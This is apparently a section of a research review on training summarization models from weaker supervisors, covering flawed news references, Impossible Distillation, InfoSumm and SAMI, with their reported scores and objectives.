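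References can be poor even when professionals write them. On CNN/DailyMail, labelers rated the overall quality of an article's first three sentences at 6.23 out of 7 on average, and the reference summary at 5.54. Adjusting for length lowered the first figure to 5.68, still above the references. In 20 of 143 cases, the opening sentences scored at least 3 points higher than the reference. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. This is probably because the references are highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

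A model that imitates such references learns to omit information and add unsupported details. But T5, a model fine-tuned on the CNN/DailyMail references, wrote better summaries than the references when it sampled at low temperature, although it copied heavily from the articles. A model can thus outperform the references it imitates when they are inconsistent and it sticks to its most probable words. The 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model, trained only on Reddit posts, did almost as well on these articles as a model of the same size fine-tuned on the news references, and its summaries were about half as long.

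These results compare two kinds of human supervision, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to supervision from a weak model. A weak model's summaries would probably be worse than Reddit users' summaries, but its judgments would also be less accurate than the labelers'.

### Imitating a smaller model's summaries

No published experiment on TL;DR, XSum or CNN/DailyMail appears to fine-tune a larger model directly on a smaller model's summaries and compare the two models' writing.

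*Domain Adaptation with Pre-trained Transformers for Query Focused Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) comes fairly close to training on summaries written by a weak model. The task is to summarize a set of documents in answer to a query. The researchers used models such as BERTSUM to write an initial reference for each document, then used human-written summaries of the whole set to produce the final reference, so the student learned partly from human writing.

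Other evidence suggests that directly imitating a weaker model would often make a strong model worse. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, imitating weaker models' answers lowered Llama's scores on general benchmarks. Llama-3-8B also wrote much better Reddit summaries than GPT-2 before any guidance, so training it to reproduce GPT-2's summaries would probably make it worse. A direct test would need scores for the weak model and for the strong model before and after fine-tuning.

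### Filtering what a weak model writes

Filtering changes what the student imitates. Suppose only 2% of a weak model's summaries are good, and a filter keeps half of the good ones but only one in 200 of the bad ones. The share of good summaries among those it keeps is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.5}{0.02\times0.5+0.98\times0.005}\approx 0.67$$

After filtering, the student learns from mostly good text, although the weak model rarely writes any. The drawback is that the filter discards about 98.5% of the output.

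#### Impossible Distillation

*Impossible Distillation for Paraphrasing and Summarization* (Jung, West and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to train a model that shortens single sentences. The training text came from GPT-2 XL for the general domain and BioGPT for the biomedical domain, each with 1.5 billion parameters. The student, T5-large, had 770 million, about half as many. Neither GPT-2 XL nor BioGPT could summarize reliably when prompted, but both could continue a passage, and different continuations of the same passage often say nearly the same thing.

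The method has four steps:

1. The writer produces a passage of one to five sentences, then 100 possible next sentences. Any two of these can serve as a source and its summary, which gives 9,900 ordered pairs.
2. Filters keep a pair only if the source implies the summary, with a score of at least 0.75 from a separate language model, and the summary is less than 80% as long as the source. Another filter removes near-duplicates.
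3. The student learns to write the summary from the source.
4. The student summarizes new sentences, and trains again on those of its own summaries that pass the same filters.

In one published pair, the source sentence describes a fairly small gas cloud that winds are blowing away from a platform and dispersing. The summary is "The gas cloud is small and blowing away, Total said." GPT-2 wrote both sentences as continuations of a passage about a gas leak, without being told to summarize.

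The final dataset has 1.5 million pairs. Six crowd workers rated 100 summaries per model on Gigaword, a benchmark for summarizing sentences from news, using a scale from 1 to 3:

| Model | Fluent | Faithful | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.55 | 2.44 | 2.32 |
| Referee, trained on text from GPT-3 | 2.45 | 2.33 | 2.41 |
| T5-large, trained on filtered pairs from a paraphrase dataset | 2.21 | 2.17 | 1.96 |
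| T5-large, trained by Impossible Distillation | 2.46 | 2.53 | 2.49 |

The student scored higher than ChatGPT on faithfulness and concision, the two qualities the filters select for, and slightly lower on fluency. The two T5-large models were trained on pairs that had passed the same summarization filters, so the source of the text matters as well as the filtering.

The paper reports results for separate parts of the method only on paraphrasing. On one benchmark, the student scored 64.0 after step 3 and 67.1 after step 4. A T5-large model trained on ChatGPT's paraphrases scored 62.9, or 64.1 when those paraphrases were filtered the same way. Filtered text from GPT-2 was therefore about as useful as filtered text from ChatGPT, although the ChatGPT set was somewhat smaller.

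Human judgment probably comes in through the model that checks whether one sentence implies another, because people helped create its training data. The method therefore combines imitation with judgment, much as best-of-N selection does. It also needs a task whose requirements can be tested with a few automatic checks. A shorter sentence that follows from the original is usually an acceptable summary, but a sentence can follow from a Reddit post and still miss the point.

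#### Longer documents

*Information-Theoretic Distillation for Reference-less Summarization* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to whole articles with a method called InfoSumm. Pythia-2.8B, which was not trained to summarize, writes a news-style text. The text's opening sentences serve as the summary and the rest as the article.

The filters need no human labels. To check whether a summary $y$ contains the important information in an article $x$, they hide some of the article's words and have T5-large guess them, with and without the summary. A pair passes if

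$$\log\frac{p(x\mid x_{\text{masked}},y)}{p(x\mid x_{\text{masked}})}>\tau\,\frac{|y|}{|x|}$$

Longer summaries have to help more, because the threshold rises with the ratio of summary length to article length. A similar test hides words in the summary and checks whether the article helps to recover them. Recovering them is harder if the summary contains invented facts. A third filter limits the summary's length.

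The researchers first collected 140,000 pairs and trained Pythia on them so that more of its output would pass. They then generated 4.5 million pairs and used them to train PEGASUS, a model with 568 million parameters. GPT-4 rated the summaries from 1 to 5:

| Model | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, prompted for a summary | 3.12 | 2.32 |
| PEGASUS, trained on human references | 4.14 | 4.05 |
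| PEGASUS, trained by InfoSumm | 4.38 | 4.21 |
| ChatGPT | 4.47 | 4.45 |

The student model, PEGASUS, wrote summaries that scored well above those of Pythia, the model that wrote its training data. But PEGASUS had been pretrained specifically for summarization, while Pythia received only a short prompt. The researchers did not score Pythia's summaries after its additional training, so the table does not show how much of the lead came from filtering.

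Without further training, the InfoSumm student also scored 4.26 on Reddit posts from TIFU, a forum for embarrassing stories that is included in the TL;DR dataset. PEGASUS trained on CNN/DailyMail references scored 4.19, and ChatGPT scored 4.38. This test is the closest to the TL;DR task, but the student was again smaller than the model that wrote its training summaries. Neither Impossible Distillation nor InfoSumm tests whether a large, capable student would gain from filtered weak text.

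### Principles instead of summaries

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*, used a method called SAMI to train a larger student, Mixtral-8x7B, which had only been pretrained. The weak supervisor, Mistral-7B-instruct, wrote principles for good summaries. One was that summaries should be brief and leave out unnecessary details, and another was that they should be thorough and include all important information. It also wrote the opposite of each principle.

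For each TL;DR post, the student receives two different sets of principles and writes a summary under each. Training then strengthens the link between each summary and the principles behind it. With $C$ sets of principles, where $y_j$ is the summary written under set $c_j$, SAMI maximizes the average of

$$\frac{1}{2C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_k\pi(y_k\mid x,c_j)}+\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x,c_j)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_k\pi(y_j\mid x,c_k)}\right]$$

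The first term rises when a set of principles makes its own summary more probable than the other summary. The second term rises when a summary is more probable under its own principles than under the others. Suppose there are two sets of principles, one calling for brevity and the other for the opposite, and a short summary is three times as probable under the first set as under the second. The second term for that summary is then $\log(3/2)\approx0.41$. It would be 0 if the principles made no difference, and it cannot exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$.

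The training objective includes no judgment of quality, and the weak supervisor never sees a post. The student must already connect the principles to suitable writing, at least weakly, because training only strengthens that connection. In the last of three rounds, the researchers restarted from the pretrained model and needed only six updates, using 768 examples. Training for too long can produce gibberish.

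#### Win rates

GPT-4 compared summaries of 250 posts. The researchers also trained Mistral-7B, the pretrained version of the weak supervisor, and repeated both experiments with principles from Claude Opus, a much stronger model.

| Student | Author of the principles | Win rate against its own pretrained model | Win rate against Mistral-7B-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-instruct | 71% | 47% |
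| Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral-7B-instruct | 63% | 65% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

The standard error of each figure is about 3 points, so it made no clear difference who wrote the principles. But the researchers had already decided that the principles should ask for concise and comprehensive summaries, so the weak model chose only the wording. The experiment does not show that a weak model can work out for itself what makes a summary good.

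The last column compares the students' summaries with the weak supervisor's own, a comparison missing from the preference-label studies on TL;DR. After training on the weak supervisor's principles, Mixtral won 65% of the time. It won slightly more than half the time before training, so SAMI added somewhat less than 15 points. Mistral-7B started well behind the weak supervisor and only came close to matching it.

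Some of Mistral-7B's gain over its pretrained version came from correcting complete failures. In one example, the pretrained model repeats the same sentence about a jealous girlfriend until it reaches the length limit, while the trained model writes a normal summary.

#### Length and other checks

In their dialogue experiment, Fränken and colleagues corrected the win rates for length. They calculated one win rate for answers longer than the pretrained model's and another for the rest, then averaged the two. They didn't correct for length on TL;DR because the principles asked for concise summaries, but they tracked average length. With Claude's principles, the summaries became shorter during training, so extra length cannot explain those gains. They conclude that explicitly asking for concise summaries can counteract SAMI's tendency to make outputs longer.

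One example from training on the weak supervisor's principles fits this conclusion. Before training, Mixtral summarized a post about a breakup in 72 words. After training, its summary was 35 words long and still mentioned the writer's loneliness and fear of the future, but it left out that the writer had expected to marry the ex.

Accuracy is harder to assess. In the dialogue experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4 which answer better followed the principles. If they asked the same question about summaries, the win rates mainly measure concision and coverage, and a fluent summary with an invented detail could still win.

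A further experiment trained Llama-3-70B on a more varied set of principles from Claude Opus, such as writing like a pirate or using emojis. The model trained on fifteen of the twenty principles. It beat its pretrained version 60% of the time on these fifteen and 63% of the time on the other five. When it reasoned about the principles before writing, its win rates were 68% and 67%. Training had therefore made it better at following written principles, including ones it had not seen.
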